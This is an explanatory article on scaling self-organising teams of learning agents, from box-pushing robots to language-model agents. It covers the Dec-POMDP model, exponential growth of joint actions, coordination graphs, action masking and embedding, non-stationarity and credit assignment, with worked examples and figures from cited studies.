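# Scaling Self-Organising Teams of Learning Agents to More Agents and More Actions

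## What a self-organising team is and what it means to scale one

A self-organising team is a group of agents that coordinate through local decisions, without a central controller. An agent is a robot or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Engineers have studied such teams for factories, logistics, traffic and disaster relief, and have more recently built them from language models, the programs behind chatbots. Such a team can adapt when conditions change, and no single member has to know everything. But the behaviour of the whole team results from many separate choices rather than a written plan, and it tends to become harder to predict as the team grows and each member can take more actions.

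Ye, Zhang and Vasilakos (2017), in *A Survey of Self-organisation Mechanisms in Multi-Agent Systems*, trace the term "self-organisation" to Ashby's work in the 1960s and give a school of fish as an example. The school holds together without a leader, although each fish keeps track only of its neighbours. They distinguish strong self-organising systems from weak ones, in which a member directs the rest, as they say a termite queen does. A strong system has no outside control and no central control within, and it can reorganise itself when its surroundings change.

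### Three robots and a box

In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how rank forms in a trained team. Three simulated robots had to push a box to a target across a bounded floor with a few obstacles, without hitting anything.

At each step a robot can move left, right, down or up, or stay where it is. These five options are its admissible actions, the actions it is able and permitted to take at that moment, and they form its action space. A rule against entering a marked zone shrinks the action space just as a wall does. The three robots' choices at one step form a joint action, and there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible joint actions.

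A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. A thermostat's policy, about the simplest possible, is to turn the heating on if the room is too cold and off otherwise. The robots' policy is a neural network that takes in positions, velocities and distances and outputs a move.

People often confuse self-organisation with emergence, partly because the two often occur together, as *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) notes. A self-organising system is one without a commander. For emergence, the survey adopts De Wolf and Holvoet's definition, in which coherent patterns at the level of the whole "dynamically arise from the interactions between the parts". An emergent behaviour is thus a pattern in the team's behaviour that nobody programmed or told any single agent to produce.

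Some of these patterns are useful. One robot may settle behind the box and push while the other two steer from the sides, a division of labour that the code doesn't assign. But two robots may also head for the same corner and collide, or reach a deadlock, in which they push from opposite sides with equal force and the box stays still. Each robot then keeps repeating a move that would be right if the other were absent.

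Chen and colleagues attribute the unpredictability to a nonlinear relation between the agents' local rules and the behaviour of the whole, so a small change in a rule can alter the outcome greatly or hardly at all. Fromm (2005), in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, also counts unforeseen faults in hardware and software as an undesirable form of emergence. Since good and bad patterns arise from the same interactions, a designer cannot simply remove the bad ones. *On Engineering and Emergence* (2006) calls the difficulty intrinsic, because engineering and autonomy interfere with each other. It recommends building small models and testing them in simulation.

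### The formal model

Researchers usually describe such a cooperative team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. "Partially observable" means that the agents do not see the full state, and "decentralised" means that each agent acts on its own information. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the model by nine items, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩. The right-hand column below shows what each item is in the box task, with the numbers Chen and colleagues used for a floor with two obstacles.

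| Symbol | Meaning | In the box task |
|---|---|---|
| I | The set of agents, n in number | Three robots |
| S | The possible states, with a probability for each starting state | True positions and velocities of everything on the floor |
| Aᵢ | The actions of agent i; one from each agent gives the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) | Left, right, down, up, stay |
| T | T(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′ | How the box moves under the combined push |
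| R | R(s, a), the immediate reward, one number for the whole team | Points for progress, penalties for collisions |
| Oᵢ | The observations that agent i can receive | Lists of 20 numbers |
| O | O(a, s′, o), the probability that the agents receive joint observation o once a has led to s′ | What the sensors report |
| H | The horizon, or number of steps | 50 |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less | 0.97 |

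With γ at 0.97, a reward 50 steps ahead counts for about 22 per cent of an immediate one. The simulated task differs from the model in one respect, because Chen and colleagues reward each robot separately. This strictly makes it a partially observable stochastic game, a wider class that includes Dec-POMDPs.

A run proceeds in steps. All agents act at once, the state changes according to T, each agent receives its own observation, and the team earns its reward. Because a single observation seldom reveals the state, it usually pays an agent to remember. Its local policy πᵢ therefore maps its history hᵢ, everything it has observed and done so far, to an action or to a probability for each action. The joint policy is the product of the local ones:

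π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

The product expresses the decentralisation. Robot 1's move can depend on h₁, but not on anything that only robot 2 has observed. The best joint policy is the one with the highest expected total reward up to the horizon:

V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Each robot's partial view makes the task much harder. If every robot saw the full state, a designer could solve the task as one large decision problem, in time polynomial in the problem's size, and give each robot its part of the solution. Solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP exactly is NEXP-complete, so in the worst case the time needed grows roughly as an exponential of an exponential. Amato adds that most real problems are too large to solve optimally, so practitioners use learning to look for good policies.

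### Three ways to train a team

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A learning algorithm records what the agents observe, what they do and what reward follows, then adjusts their policies to make rewarding actions more likely. The trained agents can act without the reward, so designers can give the algorithm more information during training than the agents will have afterwards.

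Under fully central training and execution, one controller collects all three robots' observations and picks their joint action. Single-agent methods then apply directly, and the controller can coordinate moves that separate robots could not. But the spaces of joint observations and joint actions grow exponentially with the number of agents. A team run this way is not self-organising, though it is a useful baseline.

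In fully decentralised training, each robot learns from its own observations and actions and from the reward, treating the other robots as part of the environment. This approach makes the fewest assumptions, and it is the only option when there is no central training phase. Its typical problem is non-stationarity, which means that each robot's environment keeps changing because the other robots are learning too.

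Centralised training with decentralised execution is the most common arrangement, and Chen and colleagues used it. During training, a network called a critic receives the whole team's information and scores the actions. After training, the critic is no longer used, and each robot acts only on what it observes itself. Such a team still counts as self-organising because the definition that Ye and colleagues adopt concerns commands during execution. The benefit of centralised training is less clear than its popularity suggests. Amato reports that methods with a central critic often perform about the same as decentralised ones, and sometimes worse.

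### Teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools and messages. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes a team of these agents by features such as each agent's private memory, the operations each may invoke, the channels between them, and the files or notes they share. Agents can coordinate without messaging each other, as in AIRA₂, a system for machine-learning research whose eight workers learn of one another's results only through a database of scored solutions. The nine agents of the Automated Alignment Researcher, all running Claude Opus 4.6, use a shared forum.

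Many language-model teams are not self-organising in the strict sense. Amato observes that well-known systems such as AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev are closer to central control, because their agents share all information and follow a protocol that people set by hand. The shape of the network does not determine whether a team is self-organising either. As Akhbari points out, the same channels can run under one router, under nested routers or among peers.

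Much of the formal model also applies to teams of language models. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes such a team as a Dec-POMDP in which an observation is typically a text prompt. An agent's history has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. *Learn as Individuals, Evolve as a Team* (2025) treats sending a message as one of an agent's actions and receiving one as part of its observation.

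If messages were instant, noiseless and used no resources, the best plan would be for every agent to share every observation, and the team would face the easier, centralised problem. Real messages use tokens and time, so the team also has to decide what to send, when and to whom. The tokens and time used for messages are part of the coordination cost, which is the time, messages and computation that a team spends on working together instead of on the task, plus the errors that coordination introduces.

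The two kinds of team differ most in how they are trained. According to Amato, the most common approach uses a ready-made language model as the policy and trains it no further. Because the agents' networks stay fixed, this largely removes the non-stationarity of joint learning, but also the process that would have fitted their policies to one another. One exception is *Dr. MAS* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to teams of language-model agents. These agents may share one set of weights under different role prompts or have separate weights.

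The membership of a language-model team can also change during a run. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that a Dec-POMDP assumes a fixed set of agents and a joint action at every step, whereas these teams create and remove agents, delegate work and merge results. Often only one agent is active at a time. An agent's permissions can change too, so its action set Aᵢ may change during the run. A language model can also write any text that fits within its length limit, rather than picking from five moves as a robot might. Some designers limit the model to a short list of options. In CoELA, a system for cooperating language-model agents, the planner lists the plans currently available and prompts the model to choose one.

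### Four kinds of scale

Scaling a team can mean adding agents, giving each agent more admissible actions, lengthening the task, or making the agents depend more on one another. Chen and colleagues call their team small and name the first two as next steps, along with methods for regulating and optimising emergent behaviour.

The kinds of scale interact. If a robot can choose "go round to the far side of the box" as a single action, it can complete a task in a few large moves instead of many small ones. Amato calls such extended choices macro-actions and reports that they often make both the horizon and the action space much smaller, enough to handle teams of mobile robots in warehouses.

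Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks* that the number of agents is a poor measure of difficulty. They say it also matters how far the agents depend on each other, how complex the joint states and actions are, how much communication the task requires, and how much the agents' abilities differ. If a hundred robots each push a separate box in a separate room, the task is a hundred one-robot problems, because both the transitions and the reward split into independent parts, but the task of three robots turning one box through a narrow gap can't be split this way.

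Their survey of test environments, all for agents trained by reinforcement learning, shows how loosely the count tracks the other kinds of scale.

| Environment | Agents | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC (combat in the game StarCraft II) | 2–27 | 60–400 |
| SMACv2 (its successor) | 5–20 | 200 |
| Google Research Football | 2–11 | 400–3,000 |
| Overcooked (a shared kitchen) | 2–3 | 400 |
| CityFlow (traffic signals) | 16 or 2,510 | 180 |

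SMACv2 has a lower maximum number of agents than SMAC, yet leading algorithms struggled with many of its scenarios because it randomises the team's composition and starting positions for each run. Researchers have trained controllers for 2,510 traffic signals, which was probably easier because each signal interacts mainly with its neighbours. These environments differ in several respects at once, so comparing them doesn't show how much each factor contributes to difficulty, but it does rule out ranking tasks by the number of agents.

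Counting the agents can also be difficult. Akhbari counts a language model as an agent only if it has a private memory that lasts across its turns. A critic that keeps running notes is therefore an agent, but it would be a tool if it started afresh on each call. Without such a rule, two people could report very different team sizes for the same system.

### Predicting, controlling and evaluating

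Predicting a team's behaviour means working out, before it runs, which patterns its policies will produce in a given setting. For example, we might predict whether the three robots will divide the labour or jam in the gap, and whether adding a fourth would change that. The environment involves chance, and the policies often do too, so a prediction has to cover a range of possible runs.

Controlling the team means making wanted patterns more likely and unwanted ones less likely. A designer can do this before the run, by choosing the reward, the allowed actions or the way the team is organised, or can intervene during the run. The designer can do this without fully predicting what the team will do. For example, a rule that stops any robot about to touch another would prevent many collisions even if nobody could predict where they would happen, though it might also leave two robots waiting for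 each other indefinitely.

Evaluating a team means measuring what it does. Evaluators estimate V(π) from a limited number of runs, count collisions and deadlocks, and may try to work out how much each agent contributed, a problem known as credit assignment. A good average can hide a rare failure. For example, a team that deadlocks once in a thousand runs will most likely pass a test of a hundred runs. The score can also mislead because it is usually a proxy for a quality that nobody can compute directly. Akhbari warns that as a system ranks more runs by such a score, the top-ranked run becomes more likely to be one whose score overstates its quality.

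## How the number of joint actions grows, and when that matters

If each of n agents has k admissible actions, the team has kⁿ joint actions, because any choice by one agent can be combined with any choices by the others. The three box-pushing robots, with five moves each, have 125 joint actions. Ten such robots would have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625, and a hundred would have about 8 × 10⁶⁹. If the agents have different numbers of actions, the total is the product of those numbers.

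The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team, since each extra robot with five moves multiplies it by five. Giving every robot a sixth move multiplies it by (6/5)ⁿ for a team of n robots, which is about 1.7 for three robots, 6 for ten and 83 million for a hundred. For a team of fixed size, the number grows only polynomially with the number of moves k, as kⁿ, so new moves increase it far more in a large team than in a small one.

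A trained team of decentralised agents doesn't have to go through all these combinations. Each robot scores only its own five moves, so a hundred robots compute 500 scores per step. The number of joint actions matters for a central controller that scores each one separately, and it can matter during training. According to *Tesseract* (2021), it hampers both main families of learning algorithm. Those that learn the value of each joint action struggle to represent the values accurately, while those that adjust the policies directly struggle to train the critic, which then lags behind the policies it scores.

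How much the number of joint actions matters also depends on the reward. Suppose only one joint action earns anything. Ten robots choosing at random would need about 9.8 million tries on average to find it, and a hundred robots would in practice never find it. But if each robot were rewarded separately for choosing its own correct action, each would need about five tries on average, regardless of team size.

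### The worst case needs only two agents

The formal model is hard to solve exactly even for tiny teams. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP with two agents is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve all such problems. In the worst case, exact algorithms need exponential time for a single agent with a partial view and doubly exponential time for a team.

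Part of the difficulty is that a plan must specify a move for every history of observations an agent might have. If a robot can receive two different observations at each step, a three-step plan covers 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories, and with five moves to choose from there are 5⁷ = 78,125 plans. A ten-step plan covers 1,023 histories, which gives about 10⁷¹⁵ plans for one robot. A lone robot has just as many plans, but it can summarise its history as a probability for each state and choose its moves using those probabilities. A robot with a partner must also consider what the partner may have observed and how it will act on that.

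The proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which a player must cover a square grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. Bernstein and colleagues turned the puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment shows each agent a different, randomly chosen position that the other cannot see, and each agent names a tile for its position. If the two tiles break a matching rule, the team loses a point. The agents can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if their policies follow the same correct tiling of the whole grid. Deciding whether a perfect joint policy exists is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle, whose grid can be exponentially larger than the description of the task.

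This result applies to solving the hardest cases exactly. A typical warehouse may not resemble the tiling puzzle, and agents may still be able to learn a policy that is good but not optimal. The result also doesn't imply that a task becomes hard because the team is large. Two agents are enough to make a task this hard if each has private information. Planning for a hundred robots remains easy if they work in separate rooms.

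### Testing whether the growth is really the obstacle

Researchers often cite the exponential growth in joint actions as a reason to train agents separately rather than through one controller. *Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?* (de Kock, Pretorius and Shock, 2025) tested that reasoning by comparing a central controller trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with independent agents that each learned by the same algorithm.

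They began with the Climbing game, in which two agents each pick one of three actions and share the reward in the table.

| | Second agent picks A | Second agent picks B | Second agent picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent picks A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **First agent picks B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **First agent picks C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both agents to pick A, but an independent learner is unlikely to discover this. While its partner still acts at random, the first agent gets an average reward of −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C, so it moves towards C. From there the agents can reach a reward of 7 by changing one action at a time, but they get stuck there because an agent that switches to A without its partner gets −30. A central controller treats "both pick A" as one of nine options and learns that its reward is 11.

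De Kock and colleagues built larger versions with two to seven agents and two to eight actions each, giving up to 8⁷ = 2,097,152 joint actions. They varied the length of training from 1 million to 200 million steps. Given enough training, the central controller overtook the independent learners and reached the best solution. In another game, where the agents had to find a single rewarding combination, the independent learners explored about as well as the controller.

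The central controller remained competitive on only one of three standard sets of tasks, Level-Based Foraging, with three or four agents. It learned much less from the same amount of experience in Robotic Warehouse, with two to four agents, and in SMAX, a version of the StarCraft challenge with five agents. In SMAX it also used several times as much memory as in the other two sets of tasks. De Kock and colleagues conclude that central controllers are effective only in small-scale settings.

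The experiment supports a narrower claim than the usual one. No team had more than seven agents, and the controller succeeded with seven in the simpler games but failed with five in Robotic Warehouse, where infrequent rewards may partly explain the failure. Still, the array games show that a central learner can succeed with two million joint actions, and that learning separately has its own disadvantage when good actions are rewarded only in combination.

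Memory is also a concern for other multi-agent algorithms. In *Performant, Memory Efficient and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024) developed the Sable algorithm because they found none that combined strong performance, low memory use and the ability to handle many agents. Geng and colleagues describe a trade-off in which sharing information across the team during training reduces non-stationarity but exposes the learning algorithm to the growing joint space.

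### Interchangeable agents

Many joint actions are equivalent if the agents are interchangeable. Suppose that the result depends only on how many robots choose each move, and not on which robots they are. The number of different configurations is then

C(n + k − 1, k − 1) = (n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!)

We can see why by drawing the n robots as dots in a row and placing k − 1 dividers among them. The dots before the first divider go left, those between the first and second go right, and so on. Each placement of the dividers gives one configuration.

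| Robots with five moves | Joint actions | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 35 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 4,598,126 |

With the number of moves fixed at five, the number of configurations grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of robots. Adding robots is therefore manageable, but the count still rises steeply as moves are added. A hundred robots with ten moves have about 4.3 trillion configurations.

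The task itself has to be symmetric. Moving the box with three robots is not, because pushes from behind and from the side have different effects, so it matters which robot stands where. Partial symmetry still helps. If a team of a hundred robots has fifty of each of two types, a designer can count the types separately, which gives 316,251 configurations per type and about 10¹¹ for the team. For very large groups, a mean-field approximation replaces these counts with an average or a distribution.

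### Coordination graphs

Even when agents aren't interchangeable, each may directly affect only a few others. A coordination graph records which agents interact and splits the team's value into a sum of terms, each involving a small group of agents.

Imagine three warehouse carts, A, B and C. A and B share one crossing, B and C share another, and each cart either goes or waits. The table gives made-up values for the two crossings.

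| B's choice | The other cart's choice | Value at A and B's crossing | Value at B and C's crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Wait | 5 | 2 |
| Go | Go | −10 | −10 |
| Wait | Go | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | Wait | 0 | 0 |

Variable elimination finds the best joint action by removing one agent at a time. It starts with A and works out A's best reply to each choice by B. If B goes, A should wait, for a value of 5, and if B waits, A should go, for a value of 4. It does the same for C, whose best reply is worth 2 if B goes and 4 if B waits. Only B's choice is left, and going is worth 5 + 2 = 7 while waiting is worth 4 + 4 = 8. B should therefore wait while A and C go, even though B would go in the best outcome for the first crossing alone.

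Three carts have only eight joint actions, so the method saves nothing here. But in a chain of a hundred carts with five actions each, the graph has 99 crossings with 25 entries each, or 2,475 numbers, compared with 8 × 10⁶⁹ joint actions. *Controlling Large Scale Multi-Agent Environments with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Bargiacchi, 2024) gives a less favourable example, in which there are fifty agents with ten actions each and every pair interacts. The pairwise terms have about 10⁵ entries, compared with 10⁵⁰ joint actions.

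The search can be slow even with a short list of terms. Removing an agent links all its neighbours to one another, and the computation needed for variable elimination grows exponentially with the size of the largest group linked in this way. These groups stay small in a chain, but if every pair of agents interacts, the first group includes all the remaining agents, and the method saves little or no computation over checking every joint action. The order of removal also affects the amount of computation, and finding the best order is NP-hard.

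Methods that need less computation are not guaranteed to find the best joint action. In Max-Plus, neighbouring agents repeatedly exchange messages about the value of their options. It is exact if the graph has no loops (and only one joint action is best), but otherwise it may never settle. Local search improves one agent's action at a time and can get stuck, as the independent learners did in the Climbing game.

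Bargiacchi used coordination graphs to train simulated teams of up to 300 agents. In the largest test, the agents were computers in a ring, and each could keep working or reboot. A failing computer made its neighbours more likely to fail. With two actions each, the team had about 2 × 10⁹⁰ joint actions, but the learning algorithm, Cooperative Prioritized Sweeping, only had to model how each computer depended on its neighbours. It outperformed an earlier graph-based method on this ring and on a grid of 100 agents. Bargiacchi did not run QMIX, a widely used neural-network method, at these sizes because it would have needed 400 GB of memory for 100 agents and 3,600 GB for 300.

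On a ring of twelve agents, the trained policy earned 88 per cent as much reward as a policy planned with full knowledge of the task. Bargiacchi could not compute this benchmark for the larger teams, so it is unclear how close the 300 agents came to the best possible result. The approach also assumes that the designer knows the graph, that every agent sees the true state, and that agents can communicate freely. These conditions remove the private information that makes the Dec-POMDP so hard.

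Designers can also split a team into groups. *Scalable Strategies for Cooperative and Competitive Multi-Agent Systems* (Douglas, 2026) does this in a simulated defence against attacking swarms. An evolutionary search first finds good strategies for small teams, and a second algorithm then assembles them into a large formation in polynomial time. This avoids searching the joint actions of the full formation, but it can miss plans that can't be built from small-team strategies.

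### When one agent has too many actions

A single agent can also have a large action space. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) reports that one list of all the actions in the computer game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 entries. Most of these actions are impossible at any given moment. For example, a player can't buy an item without enough gold.

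Masking removes these inadmissible actions before the agent chooses. A policy network usually gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If four actions have equal scores, each has a probability of 25 per cent. To mask one of them, the program replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000. Its probability falls to almost zero, and the other three rise to 33 per cent each. The learning update then leaves the masked action's score unchanged.

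Huang and Ontañón compared masking invalid actions with penalising them in μRTS, a simple strategy game in which a single learning agent had to gather resources on maps of four sizes. The chance that a randomly chosen square held a unit the agent could command was 12.5 per cent on the smallest map (4 × 4 squares) and about 0.35 per cent on the largest (24 × 24). With masking, the agent earned the full reward of 40 on every map. With penalties, it did so only on the smallest map, under one of the four penalty settings, and its average reward on the larger maps never exceeded 1.

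An agent trained with a mask may still need it after training. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from trained agents, the average reward fell to about 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest. Masking also requires a rule that identifies inadmissible actions quickly and correctly. With such a rule, a designer can also use masking to block unsafe actions while a team runs.

With masking, the agent still has to learn about each remaining action separately. Embedding reduces this learning by representing each action as a short list of numbers, with similar lists for actions that have similar effects. The agent can then apply what it learns about one action to similar ones. In some versions, the policy outputs a list of numbers, and the program carries out the action whose list is closest.

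*RODE* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) combined embedding with roles for teams trained by reinforcement learning. The paper tested the method on SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark, where a unit can attack any enemy or take one of six other actions. On a map with 24 enemies, each unit has 30 actions, so a team of six has 729 million joint actions.

RODE first trains a network to predict what an agent will observe next, and what reward the team will receive, after each action. A clustering algorithm then groups the actions by the embeddings this training produces, and each group becomes the action space of a role. On the map with 24 enemies, the actions formed three clear clusters: attacking, moving towards the enemy and moving away. During play, each agent picks a role every few steps and chooses only from that role's actions until it picks again.

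RODE performed best on 10 of the 14 maps, including all nine that the benchmark classes as hard or super hard. On the five easy maps it usually needed more training than the other methods, probably because those maps require little exploration. Wang and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing or changing them. Roles with unrestricted action spaces brought little benefit, and roles with randomly chosen actions did no better than QMIX. The improvement came mainly from restricting each role to actions with similar effects.

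The restriction also helped with larger teams. A policy trained with six agents still won half its games with 18, even though the policy itself was not trained further. RODE's scores are no longer the best on this benchmark, since the later *ACE* reached a 100 per cent success rate on almost all the hard and super-hard maps.

Another approach is to introduce actions gradually. *Growing Action Spaces* (2019) starts an agent with a restricted set and adds more as it learns, reusing its earlier experience and value estimates. The method also worked on large StarCraft battles, where exploring the full set at random may be too inefficient for learning to start.

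Designers can also split an action into parts. An action in μRTS has eight parts, including the unit to command, the type of action, a direction and a target. On the largest map, these parts allow 576 × 6 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 7 × 576 combinations, or about 3.6 billion. A network that scores the options for each part separately needs only 576 + 6 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 7 + 576 = 1,181 outputs.

The risk is that the best option for one part may depend on what is chosen for another, just as the best move for one robot depends on its partners' moves. A network can reduce this problem by choosing an option for each part in turn, taking its earlier choices into account. Some researchers instead treat the parts as members of a small team and borrow value decomposition, which divides the team's value among its members.

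### Tool calls and free text

A language-model agent may have only twenty tools, but a tool for sending messages or running commands accepts almost any text. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024) count |V|ᴸ possible actions for a vocabulary of |V| tokens and a text of L tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a text of fifteen tokens has about 3 × 10⁷⁰ possibilities, more than the joint actions of a hundred robots with five moves each. A length limit keeps the number finite, but it is still far too large for anyone to list or try every option.

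Splitting still works because a language model already writes one token at a time. Training can treat the text as L successive choices among |V| tokens, which requires 750,000 scores for the fifteen-token text. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) makes the same reduction and points out that a single reward for a complete action gives little guidance about individual tokens. The number of possible texts stays the same, so the model still depends on its earlier training to make sensible ones likely.

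Splitting an action into tokens can also distort the reward. If the training algorithm treats each token as a separate step and applies a discount factor of 0.97, the first token of a twenty-token action receives about 56 per cent of the credit that the last one does. Wen and colleagues show that this mismatch with the original task grows as actions get longer. They therefore discount between actions but not between the tokens within an action. They tested this with single agents on household and cooking tasks that had limited lists of actions, and on data-science coding, where the agent could write freely. Their method performed better and learned more efficiently than the methods they compared it with.

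Masking works for the parts of a tool call that a designer can list. A program can hide tools that an agent isn't permitted to use, limit a parameter to approved values, or block tokens that would break the required format. A designer can't list every harmful shell command in advance, because the effect of a command may depend on the files and programs on the machine.

A designer can still use roles by giving each agent a small set of tools, such as search for one and file editing for another. This shortens each agent's list of tools but doesn't limit what it can write into them. Embedding is less reliable for free text than for game moves. Two commands that differ by one character can have almost identical embeddings, yet one might delete a temporary folder and the other a whole project.

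Symmetry and coordination graphs also become less useful. Counting how many agents sent a message reveals little if the contents differ, although it can work when every agent votes on the same short list. A graph can still show which agents need to communicate, but variable elimination requires a value for every combination of neighbouring agents' actions. Designers can use variable elimination for choices such as which agent takes which subtask, and let the agents word their own messages.

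## Learning while the other agents learn

Agents can be hard to train together even if each has only two actions. The main reasons are non-stationarity, because the other agents are learning too, and credit assignment, because the team often shares one reward.

### When the best action keeps changing

Suppose two robots reach a narrow gap from opposite sides, and each can go or wait. The team earns 1 if exactly one robot goes, −1 if both go and collide, and 0 if both wait. If robot 1 goes with probability p, the team's expected reward is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p if robot 2 goes and p if it waits. Robot 2 therefore does better to go if p is below one third and to wait if p is above it.

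Training could then run as follows:

1. Both robots start by going 20 per cent of the time. For each of them, going is worth 0.6 and waiting 0.2, so both learn to go more often.
2. After the update, both go 60 per cent of the time. Going is now worth −0.2 and waiting 0.6, so both learn to go less often.
3. Both are back at 20 per cent, and going is better again.

Each robot's update suited a policy that its partner no longer had. Smaller updates would reduce the swings, and chance differences between the robots would then tend to grow until one went and the other waited. Updating one robot at a time also works. If robot 1 stays at 20 per cent, robot 2 learns always to go, and robot 1 can then learn always to wait. The HAPPO algorithm updates agents in sequence like this, but each agent must wait for all the earlier updates, which takes longer in a larger team (Yang and Liu, 2026, *Descent-Guided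 Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*).

In the notation of the formal model, the chance that agent i reaches state s′ after its own action aᵢ is

P(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, π₋ᵢ for their policies, and the sum runs over everything they might do. (For simplicity, the others here choose according to the state.) The rules of the environment, T, stay fixed, but P changes whenever another agent updates its policy. Single-agent learning methods usually assume that P is fixed. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that agents which each learn the values of their own actions separately have no guarantee of convergence, even with unlimited exploration. In practice such agents often do surprisingly well.

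Non-stationarity also makes stored experience outdated. Many algorithms keep past steps in a buffer and reuse them for training, but a step from when robot 1 rarely went will mislead robot 2 once robot 1 usually goes. Geng and colleagues describe several fixes, including giving old steps less weight and labelling each step with information about its age.

### Finding one agent's share of the reward

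If the team's reward is the sum of n independent contributions, R = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ, each with variance σ², then the variance of R is nσ². Each agent's own contribution accounts for 1/n of that variance, and the rest is noise to that agent.

For example, suppose σ is 1 and an agent has two actions, one of which is better by 0.5 on average. If the agent tries each action m times, the difference between the two average rewards has a standard error of about √(2n/m). The agent must try each action 32n times for the true difference to be twice the standard error.

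| Agents | Own share of the variance | Tries needed per action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 96 |
| 10 | 10% | 320 |
| 100 | 1% | 3,200 |

The number of tries grows in proportion to the team. All the agents can learn from the same runs, so a hundred agents don't each need their own 3,200.

Yang and Liu give a similar formula for the policy gradient, which is the direction in which an agent should adjust its policy to increase the expected reward. Algorithms estimate it from sampled runs, and the variance of agent i's estimate is roughly

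Var(ĝᵢ) ≈ σ²(self) + (N − 1) × σ²(others)

Yang and Liu measured this variance in a simple game where each agent sends one unit of demand to one of several resources and all agents share the penalty for congestion. The variance was 8.9 with 5 agents and about 5,700 with 1,500.

The problem grows much faster if a reward requires every agent to act correctly at once. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) consider N agents that each choose 0 or 1. Agent i chooses 1 with probability θᵢ, every θᵢ starts at 0.5, and the algorithm estimates the gradient from a single sample. They prove that the chance of this estimate pointing the right way, less than 90 degrees from the true gradient, is proportional to 0.5ᴺ.

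The reward in the proposition needs a correction. As stated, the team earns 1 whenever all agents choose the same number. "All choose 0" and "all choose 1" then contribute equal and opposite amounts to the gradient, so the true gradient is zero and no estimate can point along it. The proof works if only "all choose 1" earns the reward. The expected reward is θ₁ × θ₂ × … × θ_N, and the true gradient is positive for every agent. A sample in which all choose 1 gives each agent a gradient of 2, and any other sample gives 0. The chance of a nonzero gradient is exactly 0.5ᴺ, which is 12.5 per cent for three agents, about 0.1 per cent for ten and 8 × 10⁻³¹ for a hundred.

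The remaining samples are uninformative rather than wrong, so the proposition describes a failure of exploration. Any team faces the same failure when only one joint action earns a reward. Larger batches help small teams. With ten agents, a batch of 1,000 samples has a 62 per cent chance of containing at least one useful sample, but no practical batch size would help a team of a hundred. Most real tasks give some reward for partial success, so the linear growth in the table is often a better guide.

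### Lazy agents

Some agents may stop contributing altogether. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. One agent learns a useful policy, and another learns to do little because its exploration hinders the first agent and lowers the team's reward.

They illustrate it with two football players whose team earns a reward for each goal. Once one player becomes the better scorer, the other's shots earn less reward on average, so the weaker player learns to avoid shooting. That player then gets no practice, and the team never gains a second scorer. Sunehag and colleagues observed this behaviour when they trained one central controller for two agents in a maze.

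In a large team, a lazy agent is hard to detect from the shared reward. Suppose a hundred agents each independently contribute 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The total then averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so losing one agent's contribution lowers it by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Critics with information about every agent

Centralised training reduces non-stationarity by telling the critic what the other agents did. In Lowe and colleagues' algorithm, MADDPG, each agent has its own critic during training. This critic takes in information about the whole team, x, and the actions of all N agents. For policies that choose at random among actions, agent i then follows the gradient

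∇J(θᵢ) = E[∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) × Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N)]

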